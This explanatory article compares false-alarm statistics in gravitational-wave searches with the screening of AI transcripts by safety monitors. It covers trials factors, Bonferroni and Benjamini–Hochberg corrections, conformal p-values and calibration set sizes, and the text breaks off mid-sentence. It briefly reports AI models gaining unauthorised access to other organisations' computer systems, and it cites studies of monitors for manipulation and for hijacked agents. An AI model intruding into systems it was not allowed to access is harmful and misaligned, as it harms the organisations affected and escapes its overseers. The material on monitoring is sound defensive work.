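# False alarms in searches for rare events: gravitational-wave methods and the screening of AI logs

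## Why searching many places produces false alarms

A search for rare events looks through a large body of data for a few items of a particular kind, such as a brief signal in a noisy recording or a fraudulent payment among millions of honest ones. Noise or harmless material sometimes resembles the target by chance, and an alarm it triggers is a false alarm. The more material the search covers, the more often this happens. Statisticians study the problem as multiple comparisons. Physicists call it the look-elsewhere effect, because a striking result in one place is weaker evidence if the searchers would have found the same result just as striking anywhere else.

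### A stream of noise and a store of transcripts

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space produced by violent events such as the merger of two black holes. Detectors record them as minute changes in the relative length of two long arms. The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations run the detectors and publish the main catalogue of these events. The methods paper for its fifth release, *GWTC-5.0* (2026), describes the data as mostly noise, with an occasional detectable signal. Most of their search programs start from a bank of templates, which are waveforms calculated for mergers of many different masses and spins. A program slides each template along each detector's data, marks the moments when the match passes a threshold, and then checks for a match at nearly the same moment in another detector. Each template at each moment is a trial, meaning a place where the search could raise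 an alarm. A single day contains 864,000 tenths of a second, and in each of them noise could match any of the templates by chance.

The other search is through text. When an AI system talks with a user or works on a task, its developer can store a log of what happened. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other bodies, lists what such logs can hold: the messages and instructions given to the model; its answers, written reasoning and calls to tools such as a web browser or a command line; whatever those tools returned; and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. A transcript is the stored record of one conversation, or of one run of an agent, which is a system that works through a task in a loop and picks its own next step.

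Developers analyse transcripts to learn what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They also use them to check that a test worked as intended, since an agent may fail a coding task only because the test environment lacked a tool. The guide's worked example concerns hacking exercises on which models scored unexpectedly low. The researchers read some transcripts and found that models had declined key steps as "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few of these refusals but missed others, because the models phrased them in many ways, so the researchers had a language model classify whole transcripts.

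Refusals are common enough to show up in a small sample, but some harmful acts are so rare that developers have to search all their transcripts. In September 2026 Anthropic described a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, prompted by cases in which its models had got into other organisations' computer systems without authorisation. Such a search uses a monitor, which is a classifier or language model that scores each transcript for a stated harmful behaviour. Each transcript, or each step within one, is then a trial.

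### The chance of at least one false alarm

Suppose that a search makes n trials, that no true event is present, and that noise sets off an alarm in any one trial with probability p. A given trial stays quiet with probability 1 − p. If the trials are independent, so that an alarm in one makes an alarm in another neither more nor less likely, all n of them stay quiet with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm is whatever remains:

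1 − (1 − p)^n

For small p, 1 − p is almost exactly e^(−p), and (1 − p)^n is therefore almost exactly e^(−np). This gives the Poisson form of the same result, which takes its name from the distribution that describes counts of rare independent events:

1 − e^(−np)

*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026), a review of the problem in particle physics, derives this form by dividing a continuous range into more and more regions, each with a smaller and smaller chance of a false alarm. The result depends only on the product np, which is the expected number of false alarms. When np is 0.01, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1%. At 0.1 it is 9.5%, at 1 it is 63%, and at 5 it is above 99%.

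The size of a trial also matters, because a false-alarm rate that is low per step can be high per transcript. If an agent works for 200 steps under a monitor that wrongly flags one harmless step in a thousand, the chance that a harmless run raises at least one alarm is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%.

The trials are seldom exactly independent. Neighbouring templates have similar shapes, so a burst of noise that matches one will probably match the next, and a store of AI logs may contain thousands of runs of the same task. False alarms then come in clumps. The expected number is still np, but the chance of at least one is usually lower than the formula for independent trials gives, because the alarms are concentrated on fewer occasions. The search behaves as if it had fewer trials, and much of the statistical work on corrections goes into estimating that smaller number.

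A p-value is the probability that noise alone gives a result at least as extreme as the one observed. In a search, the local p-value is the probability of such a result from noise alone in the one place where it turned up, and the global p-value is the probability of one anywhere in the search. Lyons (2014), in *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics*, illustrates the difference with a chance meeting with a long-lost colleague on the London underground. The meeting would have been a great coincidence only if Lyons had wondered beforehand about meeting that particular person. The ratio of the global p-value to the local one is called the trials factor. When the ATLAS experiment at CERN announced the Higgs boson, the local p-value was 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ and the global p-value over the full range of masses searched was 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, a trials factor of about 100.

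A global p-value means little unless its author states what counts as "anywhere", which is partly a matter of choice. Lyons writes that for a graduate student with one histogram, it means any relevant mass in that histogram, but for the director general of CERN, who wants no false discovery from any experiment in the laboratory, it covers all of those experiments. Similarly, a team searching a store of transcripts can count only the transcripts that its final monitor scored, or it can also count the earlier versions of the monitor and the other behaviours it looked for.

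### How fast the tail falls

Everything so far assumes that p is known. In practice, p depends on the distribution of scores for harmless material, especially the far end, or tail, where the false alarms come from.

Gaussian noise follows the bell curve. Physicists measure how extreme a result is in standard deviations (σ) from the average. For large Z, the chance that Gaussian noise exceeds Zσ is roughly e^(−Z²/2) / (Z√(2π)). Because the exponent contains Z², each additional σ reduces the probability by a larger factor: about 43 from 3σ to 4σ, 110 from 4σ to 5σ, and 290 from 5σ to 6σ.

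Particle physicists set their usual discovery threshold, 5σ, to account for many trials. In 1968, when they looked for new particles as bumps in histograms, Arthur Rosenfeld estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Under a bell curve, a 4σ fluctuation occurs about once in 32,000 trials, so the field could expect about three a year from chance alone. A 5σ fluctuation has a probability of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ per trial, so the field could expect one about every 35 years. Grosso and colleagues also retell a story about GAME, a computer program that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated from a smooth curve. The first time it was used, the experimenter picked out two simulated histograms as significant and dismissed all the others, including the real one.

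Rosenfeld's arithmetic works only if the noise is Gaussian. Noise is heavy-tailed if extreme values occur more often than they would under a Gaussian distribution. The table compares the Gaussian with an invented heavier tail. The two agree at 3σ, but beyond that the heavier tail's probability falls by only a factor of ten for each additional σ.

| Threshold | Bell curve: chance per trial | Bell curve: false alarms in 100 million trials | Heavier tail: chance per trial | Heavier tail: false alarms in 100 million trials |
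|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 1 in 740 | 135,000 | 1 in 740 | 135,000 |
| 4σ | 1 in 32,000 | 3,200 | 1 in 7,400 | 13,500 |
| 5σ | 1 in 3.5 million | 29 | 1 in 74,000 | 1,350 |
| 6σ | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | 1 in 740,000 | 135 |

A modest rise in the threshold removes nearly all false alarms when the noise is Gaussian, but with the heavier tail the same rise leaves 135 at 6σ, more than a thousand times as many as Gaussian noise would produce. A few hundred harmless examples would not reveal the difference, since almost all of them would lie below 3σ.

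The noise in real detectors has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are more common than a bell curve predicts. It includes glitches, short disturbances that can imitate a signal, which are the main source of candidates in coherent WaveBurst, one of the catalogue's search programs. Gravitational-wave astronomers therefore measure how often their own noise produces a given score instead of calculating the rate from a bell curve.

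There is even less reason to expect a bell curve for AI transcripts. A harmless hacking exercise contains many of the same commands as a real intrusion, and a crime story may contain a plan for a poisoning. Such material scores high because of its content and will probably score high again if the monitor runs a second time, so "noise" is a loose word for it. The formulas still apply if p is the measured share of harmless transcripts that raise an alarm and the calculation allows for near-copies.

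### How many of the alarms are true

Suppose now that the store does contain some true events. Four quantities describe the outcome. Prevalence, π, is the share of transcripts that contain the behaviour. Recall is the share of true events that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless transcripts that do. Precision is the share of alarms that are true. Bayes' rule connects them:

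precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π))

The numerator is the share of all transcripts that are both harmful and flagged, and the denominator is the share that are flagged, harmful or not. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a work on how people rely on AI advice, gives the standard medical example. A mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and clears 90% of healthy women, and 1% of the women screened have cancer. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy women, so only about 7% of the women who test positive have cancer.

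A store of AI transcripts can be far more lopsided. In an invented case, 10 of 100 million transcripts contain the harmful act, and a very good monitor has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful transcripts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 9 in 1,009, or about 0.9%. To raise precision to one half without losing recall, the developer would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 1 in 11 million.

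On a test set that was half harmful and half harmless, the same monitor would have a precision of 99.999%. A larger test of harmless material might not expose the problem either, because 10,000 harmless transcripts would produce an average of 0.1 false alarms, and nine in ten such tests would produce none. If the false alarms are independent, their number varies by about 32 in either direction from one such store to another. That variation is too large for the 9 true alarms to be detectable from the total number of alarms, so somebody has to read the flagged transcripts.

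Researchers who test monitors have begun to report precision at more realistic prevalences. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) applies the formula above to language models that judge whether another model's output hides an intention to manipulate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, precision was high only because prevalence in the test was high, and it collapsed at a prevalence of 5%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour before it happens, uses a prevalence of 8%. Both prevalences are far higher than in the invented store, where π is one in ten million. A monitor can also rank harmful material above harmless material quite well and still produce mostly false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports one such detector, which raised about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the runs contained an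 attack.

Precision, then, depends on how common real events are as well as on the monitor. Particle physicists saw this with classifiers that pick out jets of particles containing a b quark. Grosso and colleagues note that at CERN's LEP collider, a larger share of the same classifier's tags could be false in the later, higher-energy running simply because a smaller share of the jets contained a b quark. Physicists therefore tend to quote recall and the false-positive rate, under other names, since both stay the same across samples as long as the two classes themselves do not change.

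### Surprise and precision

The look-elsewhere effect and this base-rate problem have different causes, but people often treat them as one problem because both get worse in a large search for something rare. The look-elsewhere effect concerns how surprising the best candidate is, which depends on the noise and the number of trials, whereas the base-rate problem concerns how many alarms are true and depends on prevalence.

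In the invented store, precision and the global p-value can change independently. If the store doubles to 200 million transcripts with 20 true events, precision stays at 0.9%, because n does not appear in the formula for precision. But the expected number of false alarms rises from 1,000 to 2,000, and the global p-value for any given score rises too. If the store instead stays at its original size but contains no true events, precision falls to zero while the global p-value for a given score does not change.

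A candidate with a small global p-value can still be a false alarm. Suppose the top transcript in the store has a score that harmless transcripts reach once in 10 billion. Over 100 million trials, np is 0.01, so the global p-value is about 1%. If the prior probability that the store held a true event was one in a thousand, and any such event was certain to score this high, the probability that the store holds one is now about one in eleven.

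Gravitational-wave catalogues print a number for each question. A candidate's false-alarm rate is the expected rate at which noise produces candidates that rank at least as high, and real signals play no part in its definition. The probability that the candidate is astrophysical does need an estimate of how common real signals are:

p_astro(x) = R_astro f(x) / (R_astro f(x) + R_noise b(x))

Here R_astro and R_noise are the rates of real and noise candidates, and f(x) and b(x) describe how often each kind receives the ranking x. This is the precision formula applied to alarms at one score instead of all alarms above a threshold. The companion results paper, also titled *GWTC-5.0* (2026), shows how much the threshold matters. With a loose limit of two false alarms a day in at least one search program, the collaborations had 1,886 candidates from the latest observing period, but only 161 had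 a p_astro of at least one half and survived later checks.

Whether low precision is a fault depends on how people use the alarms. Grosso and colleagues distinguish the end of an analysis, where physicists announce a discovery and want no false alarms, from the early stages, where they select material for further study and can tolerate some. The monitor in the invented example would be useless as proof that any one transcript was harmful, but it would be a very good first filter. It would cut 100 million transcripts to about 1,000, which a small team could read in a few weeks, though it would miss one true event in ten.

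## Statistical corrections for many trials, and what they assume

### The Bonferroni bound

The simplest remedy for a large number of trials is a stricter threshold for each one. Suppose a team runs N trials and will accept a probability α, say 5%, of raising any false alarm at all. Under the Bonferroni correction, it raises an alarm only where the local p-value is α/N or less. If every trial contains only noise, then

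P(at least one pᵢ ≤ α/N) ≤ Σ P(pᵢ ≤ α/N) ≤ N × (α/N) = α

The first inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, even if the events are dependent. The second requires only that the p-values are valid, meaning that noise gives a p-value of u or less with probability at most u. So the proof doesn't assume independent trials or Gaussian noise.

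The correction does need p-values that are valid at α/N, because multiplying an inaccurate p-value by N doesn't fix it. That threshold can lie very far into the tail. With 100 million transcripts and α at 5%, it is 5 in 10 billion. A method can give accurate p-values around 0.05 and very inaccurate ones at that level. For example, a team that assumed a bell curve for the heavier-tailed noise in the previous section's table would expect 0.1 false alarms from a cut at 6σ and get 135.

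The Šidák correction, which is exact for independent trials, is the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N from the previous section. It is only slightly less strict than Bonferroni. For six trials and α at 5%, Grosso and colleagues give per-trial thresholds of 0.00833 for Bonferroni and 0.00851 for Šidák. The correction is mild anyway in a search with few trials. For GW150914, the first gravitational wave that LIGO detected, the trials factor was 3.

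### Overlapping trials and the effective number

This generality makes the bound too strict when trials overlap. If all N trials were copies of one another, the chance of any false alarm at a threshold of α/N would be only α/N, and the search would miss real events for no benefit.

Grosso and colleagues show the effect in a simulated search for a bump in a smoothly falling spectrum. For a peak with a local significance of about 3.2σ, scanning 100 evenly spaced masses gave a trials factor of 48, and scanning 350 masses over the same range gave 50. A Bonferroni correction would have given trials factors of 100 and 350. The extra masses were so close to the original ones that the fits used nearly the same events, so they added almost no new chances for noise to produce a peak.

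The direct way to find the right factor is to simulate the whole search on noise alone many times and record the highest peak in each simulation. For a p-value at the 5σ level, this takes around 10 million simulations. *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics* (Gross and Vitells, 2010) proposed a method that needs about a hundred simulations.

Picture a curve with the possible mass of a new particle along the horizontal axis and a test statistic on the vertical axis. In large samples the statistic is the square of the local significance, so a height of 25 corresponds to 5σ. An upcrossing is a point where the curve rises through a given level. If the curve exceeds some high level c anywhere, then either it starts above c or it crosses c upwards at least once. The chance of at least one upcrossing is never more than the expected number of them, which gives

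global p-value ≤ local p-value + expected upcrossings of c

Upcrossings of a high level are too rare to count in a small set of simulations, but a low level c₀ has several in almost every one. The statistician R. B. Davies had already worked out how the expected number falls as the level rises. When the fit has one free signal strength, it falls as an exponential:

expected upcrossings of c = (expected upcrossings of c₀) × e^(−(c − c₀)/2)

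A physicist can therefore count upcrossings at c₀ and calculate the expected number at higher levels. In their example, Gross and Vitells placed a possible bump on a smooth background and ran 100 noise-only simulations, which crossed the level 0.5 an average of 4.34 times each. At a height of 25, the formula gives 4.34 × e^(−12.25), or about 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ expected upcrossings. The local p-value at that height, counting deficits as well as excesses, is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the trials factor is about 37. They also compared the bound with roughly a million full simulations, and the two agreed very well for high peaks.

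The result corresponds to about 5.6 effectively independent regions in the mass range. The trials factor is larger than 5.6 because the fit also moves to the exact top of the fluctuation within each region. This second effect grows with the height of the peak, and at 3σ the same calculation gives a trials factor of about 24. A search therefore can't use the same "effective number of trials" at every threshold.

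The extrapolation from c₀ to c assumes that the curve is smooth, that its height at any fixed mass follows the chi-squared distribution (the distribution of a squared Gaussian variable), and that the scan is fine enough to catch every crossing. When Grosso and colleagues scanned points too far apart to be related, with a reference level of 0.5, the method overestimated the trials factor by about two.

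A store of transcripts has no equivalent of this curve. Transcripts have no natural order along which a monitor's score would vary smoothly, and there's no reason for the score to follow a chi-squared distribution. Grosso and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about machine-learned detectors in physics, and instead use simulation or cruder tools such as the Bonferroni correction.

### Controlling the share of false alarms

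Bonferroni and the Gross–Vitells method both limit the probability of at least one false alarm, which statisticians call the family-wise error rate. That standard is harsh for a first filter, because people will read its alarms anyway. If one of 20 alarms is false, the whole search counts as an error under this standard, even though 95% of the alarms were right.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, where a search with no alarms counts as zero. It is roughly one minus the precision that a team can expect. The standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For m tests and a target FDR of q:

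1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with the limit k × q/m.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Raise an alarm for that p-value and for every smaller one.

Here are ten invented p-values with q at 0.10.

| Rank k | p-value | Limit, k × 0.10/10 | At or below limit? | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | yes |
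| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 0.033 | 0.03 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.04 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 0.081 | 0.05 | no | no |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.06 | no | no |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.07 | no | no |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.08 | no | no |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.09 | no | no |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.10 | no | no |

The largest rank that passes is 4, so the procedure raises four alarms. The third p-value is among them even though it exceeds its own limit. Bonferroni at the same level would use a limit of 0.01 for every p-value and raise two alarms. Without any correction, there would be five.

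The limits come from estimating the share of alarms that are false. If a team flags every p-value up to t, noise produces at most about mt alarms. With k alarms in total, the false share is at most about mt/k, which stays at or below q as long as t is no more than kq/m. Each additional small p-value therefore raises the limit for the rest.

How much this helps depends on how many true events there are. Grosso and colleagues simulated a search through 50 classes of collision, 10 of which contained a real signal, with both error rates set at 5%. Bonferroni found an average of 3.4 of the 10 signals and raised at least one false alarm in 4% of searches. Benjamini–Hochberg found an average of 4.9 but raised at least one false alarm in 22% of searches. If no true events exist, the advantage disappears, because every alarm is then false and the FDR equals the probability of raising any alarm.

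The guarantee holds when the tests are independent. It also holds under a kind of positive dependence that Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) define precisely in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Roughly, learning that a harmless item has a larger p-value must never make larger p-values less likely for the other items. Benjamini and Yekutieli proved that the procedure remains valid under any other dependence if the user first divides q by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 100 million tests that sum is about 19, so a user with a target of 10% would run the procedure with q at about 0.5%.

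The FDR is also only an average. When false alarms come in clumps, the false share in a single search can be far above q. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) argue more generally in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* that practitioners usually care about the data at hand, so an average over hypothetical repetitions may not reassure them much.

### Logs that keep arriving

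Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the p-values before it can sort them. A company that monitors its models in use can't wait for a complete set, because new transcripts keep arriving and an intrusion may need a response the same day. Online procedures set the threshold for each test before its p-value arrives, using only the results of earlier tests.

Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, describe the main family of these methods as budgeting. The monitoring team starts with a small stock of "alpha-wealth", spends some on each test, and earns more with each alarm. In a standard version called LORD++, the sum of the thresholds used so far can never exceed q times the number of alarms so far (or q, if there have been none). That sum is about the number of false alarms to expect if everything is harmless, so the rule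 keeps the estimated share of alarms that are false at or below q.

When alarms are rare, the budget allows only very small thresholds. Suppose the initial wealth is 0.05 and the first 100 million transcripts produce no alarm. The thresholds for those transcripts can add up to at most 0.05, so they average at most 5 in 10 billion, the same as the Bonferroni figure from earlier. LORD++ also spends its wealth fastest at the start and just after each alarm, so it suits events that come in bursts better than events that come once a year. Two later procedures, SAFFRON and ADDIS, waste less of the budget, but all three need the p-values of harmless transcripts to be independent of the others for full FDR control. Variants with a slightly weaker guarantee exist for tests that depend only on their near neighbours.

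Lu and colleagues add a feature suited to monitoring, where a reviewer often finds out after an alarm whether it was true. When the reviewer confirms a true event, the procedure removes that test's threshold from the running total, so later tests can use that amount. This works even if reviewers check only the flagged items and report back late.

A team may also repeatedly test the same growing body of evidence, for instance by checking each week whether a model misbehaves more often than its predecessor. This raises the chance of a false alarm, an effect Grosso and colleagues call "look-elsewhen". They discuss e-values as a remedy. An e-value is a non-negative score whose average under noise is at most 1, so under noise it reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time. If the team multiplies e-values from successive independent batches, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 under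 noise is still at most 5%, however often the team checks. An average of e-values is also an e-value, however they depend on one another, and the online FDR procedure e-LOND uses e-values for tests with arbitrary dependence.

### P-values from ranks

All of these procedures start from valid p-values, and a language model that rates a transcript 8 out of 10 for suspicion has not supplied one. One way to get them is to run the same monitor on a calibration set of n transcripts that are known to be harmless. The conformal p-value of a new transcript is

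p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 harmless calibration transcripts score at least as high as the new transcript, p is 5/1,000. A new transcript that is harmless and of the same kind as the calibration transcripts is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of coming in the top five is 5 in 1,000. Tied scores can only make p larger, so they don't add false alarms. Because this argument uses only ranks, it holds for any noise distribution, including one with heavy tails.

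That argument assumes that the new harmless transcript is "of the same kind" as the calibration transcripts. The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that shuffling them together must leave all the probabilities unchanged. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, show what happens when this condition fails. They used simulated collider data and calibrated on events from outside the mass window they were searching. Background events inside the window had slightly higher scores, so a threshold meant to flag 5% of them flagged 8.7%. The figure was the same with 100 calibration events as with 380,000, because adding events from outside the window only gave a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

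They corrected the problem by giving more weight to calibration events that resembled those in the window. This brought the rate back to 5.0% but roughly doubled the typical p-value of a real signal. Another option is to calibrate separately within groups, which for AI logs might mean comparing hacking exercises only with other hacking exercises. Each group then needs enough harmless examples of its own.

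A calibration set may also contain a few true events that nobody noticed, but this is less dangerous. High-scoring true events in the set make every new transcript look less unusual, so the search raises fewer alarms than it should, both true and false. In Araz and Spannowsky's simulation, 5% contamination of the calibration set lowered the false-positive rate from a nominal 5% to about 0.9%.

Every new transcript is ranked against the same calibration set, so the p-values depend on one another. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proves that this dependence is of the positive kind that Benjamini–Hochberg allows, but that it invalidates Fisher's method, which pools many p-values to test whether a batch contains any outlier. With three times as many new items as calibration items, a nominal 5% error rate for Fisher's method becomes 20.5%. The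 Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so a team with an unlucky set can get too many false alarms in every search that uses it.

### What a small p-value costs

A conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), however extreme the transcript. That is a serious limit when events are rare. Benjamini–Hochberg can raise k alarms only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m, so the calibration set must satisfy

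n + 1 ≥ m / (q × k)

*What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design* (2026) derives this condition for a problem in gene editing. To certify a single guide molecule out of 2,000 candidates at an FDR of 10%, a laboratory would need 19,999 validated calibration examples, but the public data set had ten.

The table gives the requirement for 100 million transcripts and an FDR of 10%.

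| Alarms | Largest p-value allowed | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | 100 million |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 million |

A hundred alarms would thus require about 10 million harmless examples, assuming there are close to a hundred true events to find. The hypothetical store in the previous section had only 10. To flag those 10 with few false alarms, the team would need about 100 million harmless transcripts, as many as the store contains.

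A better monitor does not remove this limit. *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* makes the argument in general form. In the invented store, with 1 million calibration examples, Benjamini–Hochberg must raise at least 1,000 alarms or none. At most 10 of them can be true, so at least 99% would be false. The 10% FDR guarantee still holds, but only because the procedure can raise alarms in at most about one search in ten. *Beyond Validity* (2026) studies the same limit in simulations with a perfect detector, where every anomaly outscores the whole calibration set and receives a p-value of 1/(n + 1).

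The difficulty is less visible on easier problems. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) ran the procedure on a public Space Shuttle data set with 1,000 calibration examples and a target FDR of 20%. It found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its alarms were false. But with those settings, the procedure must flag at least one observation in 200 or none at all. Their software can also fit a smooth curve to the calibration scores and read much smaller p-values off it, but they warn that this gives up the guarantee. It again requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, in the region where there are no data to check it.

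### The rule of three

Sometimes a team has a fixed threshold and simply wants to know how high its false-positive rate could be. Suppose it runs the monitor on n independent harmless examples and gets no false alarms. If the true rate is p, the probability of this outcome is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which so clean a result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

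The Poisson approximation from the previous section turns this into e^(−np) = 0.05, so np = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, and

p ≈ 3/n

If a detector raises no false alarms on 10,000 harmless examples, the rule of three puts its false-alarm rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, 100 million transcripts could still produce 30,000 false alarms. To certify a rate below 1 in 100 million, a team needs about 300 million harmless examples with no false alarms. A single false alarm raises the requirement to about 474 million.

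A monitor whose true rate was exactly 1 in 100 million would fail the 300-million-example test 95% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 2.8 billion. Researchers have calibrated some AI monitors on sets many orders of magnitude smaller.

The factor of three also explains what Bates and colleagues mean by an unlucky calibration set. If a team sets its threshold at the highest of n calibration scores, the false-positive rate averages 1/(n + 1) over possible sets, but one team in twenty will get a set that gives a rate above 3/n.

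This limit assumes that the runs are independent, which the Bonferroni bound does not require. Ten million harmless runs made up of 10,000 tasks repeated 1,000 times each count as far fewer than 10 million independent examples, because a monitor that correctly ignores one run of a task will probably ignore the next. If the outcome depended only on the task, there would be 10,000 independent examples, and the limit would be 3 in 10,000.

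### Trials that nobody counted

So far N has been a known number, but people often run more trials than they count. In a dispute over a possible new particle with a mass near 151 GeV, the physicists who reported the signal had multiplied their local p-value by 5. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* calculated the factor by simulation and got about 12, which left a global significance of about 3.5σ. That factor covered only the scan over mass. The Comment argues that the count should include every test the physicists would have run if the data had come out differently, but nobody outside the team knew what those tests were.

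A team that searches AI logs makes many such choices. Suppose it tries 20 wordings of the monitor's prompt and keeps the one that gives the most striking top candidate. A Bonferroni correction would multiply the p-value by 20. The wordings will mostly agree, so the right factor is less than 20 but more than 1. If the team would have tried a twenty-first wording had the first 20 found nothing, that untried wording counts too. Adding categories has a more obvious effect, since checking 100 million transcripts for ten kinds of behaviour makes a billion tests.

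Rewriting a prompt can also spoil the calibration set. If a team reads the false alarms in its harmless examples and rewords the prompt until they go away, the rule of three no longer applies, because the prompt has been tuned to those examples. The team would need fresh harmless examples to measure the final prompt's false-alarm rate.

Moving the threshold after seeing the results causes a similar problem. Song and colleagues describe a researcher who sets the FDR at 5%, finds very little, and raises it to 10%. The guarantee no longer holds, because the level now depends on the data. They propose instead a curve that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, lies above the true share of false alarms at every threshold at once, so the researcher can pick any threshold after seeing the results. The curve also bounds the actual share in the data being analyzed, whereas the FDR is an average over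 repeated experiments.

Physicists correct for a complicated set of choices by running the whole analysis on noise. When the CDF experiment near Chicago scanned 5,036 mass distributions for anything unusual, its analysts ran the same scan over simulated background and recorded the most extreme result each time. This accounted for both the number of distributions and the overlap between them. Grosso and colleagues recommend the same method when several machine-learned detectors are applied to one data set. The equivalent for a monitor would be to run every wording and category on the harmless calibration transcripts, keep the most extreme result for each transcript, and rank new transcripts against those results.

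### Detectors that learn from the data they search

A single test that uses machine learning can contain many hidden trials. In *Look everywhere effects in anomaly detection*, Hein, Nachman and Shih (2025) studied detectors that physicists train on the same data they search. The physicists train a classifier to tell the real data apart from a sample of pure background. If the real data contain an unexpected signal, the classifier should learn to pick it out. The physicists then count the events with the highest scores and calculate how surprising that count would be if there were only background.

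This procedure effectively runs many tests, even though it produces one p-value. During training, the classifier searches the whole data set for any region where the real data exceed the background, and a finite sample always contains some such regions by chance. To measure the effect of this search, Hein and colleagues applied the procedure many times to data that contained no signal. A valid method should give p-values below 0.01 in 1% of such runs.

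They began with a version simple enough to follow by eye. They drew 25,000 points from a two-dimensional bell curve, divided the plane into 25 squares and chose the square with the largest excess over expectation. They then repeated the exercise with neural networks and with boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small sets of yes-or-no rules, and finally moved to simulated particle collisions with 120,000 events and four measured features per event. Each time they compared three ways of using the data:

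- training and testing on the same events;
- training on one set and testing on a separate set of equal size;
- five-fold cross-validation, in which they trained on four fifths of the events, tested on the remaining fifth, and rotated until they had tested on every event once.

Training and testing on the same events gave badly miscalibrated p-values with every kind of detector. The miscalibration was worse on the collision data than on the bell curve, probably because the collision data has four features instead of two, which gives noise more ways to stand out. For the decision trees and one version of the neural network, the calculated p-value was sometimes exactly zero, and no correction could be fitted. With separate training and test sets, the p-values were correct throughout.

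Cross-validation fell in between. Although no event is scored by a classifier that has seen it, a large chance excess is likely to show up in several of the five parts. Classifiers trained on different parts then learn the same false target, and each one's test part contains some of it. Increasing the number of parts made this worse, because the training sets overlapped more. Stopping the neural network's training early removed the error on the bell-curve data but did little for decision trees.

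When Hein and colleagues added real signals, classifiers trained on all the data recognised them best, and those trained on half, the safest method, recognised them worst. They concluded that cross-validation with a small correction is often a good compromise and that a truly independent test set is always safe. They used simulated data with a known background, which a real search doesn't have.

A language model with a fixed prompt does not learn from the logs it reads, so it avoids this problem. Grosso and colleagues make the same distinction in physics, where a classifier that is finished before anyone looks at the data adds no hidden trials. The problem returns if the team fine-tunes the monitor on the logs it is searching, or learns from the top candidates and rewords the prompt to catch more like them. The team could develop the prompt on half of the store and count alarms only in the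 other half. But with 10 true events in 100 million transcripts, it would have about five events for developing the prompt and five left to find.

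## How gravitational-wave searches measure their false-alarm rate

To establish a very small p-value, gravitational-wave astronomers, like a team searching transcripts, need an enormous number of examples that contain no real event. They can produce these easily by shifting one detector's record in time relative to the other's, so that any match between the two must be accidental. For GW150914, they turned 16 days of data into the equivalent of 608,000 years of noise.

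The analysis used PyCBC, one of the search programs behind the current catalogue. *The PyCBC search for gravitational waves from compact binary coalescence* (Usman, Nitz and colleagues, 2015) describes how the program works, and *GW150914* (Abbott, Abbott and colleagues, 2016) reports the results.

### From raw data to a ranked list

The two LIGO detectors are about 3,000 km apart, at Hanford in Washington state and Livingston in Louisiana. Between September 12 and October 20, 2015, they ran simultaneously for 18.4 days. The astronomers threw out 20.7 hours of data from times when an instrument was faulty or unstable, and PyCBC then dropped every stretch shorter than 2,064 seconds. After smaller cuts for data quality, 16 days remained. PyCBC also blanked out half a second of data for each of 450 glitches with a loudness above 300, on a scale where GW150914 registered about 10.

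The search used about 250,000 templates, covering mergers with a total mass between 2 and 100 times that of the Sun. A real merger's masses and spins usually fall between those of the templates, so the templates have to be close together. Abbott and colleagues simulated 100,000 signals to check the spacing, and more than 99% of them lost less than 3% of their strength through the mismatch between signal and template.

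PyCBC compares each template with each detector's data by matched filtering, which calculates how well the two agree at each time t:

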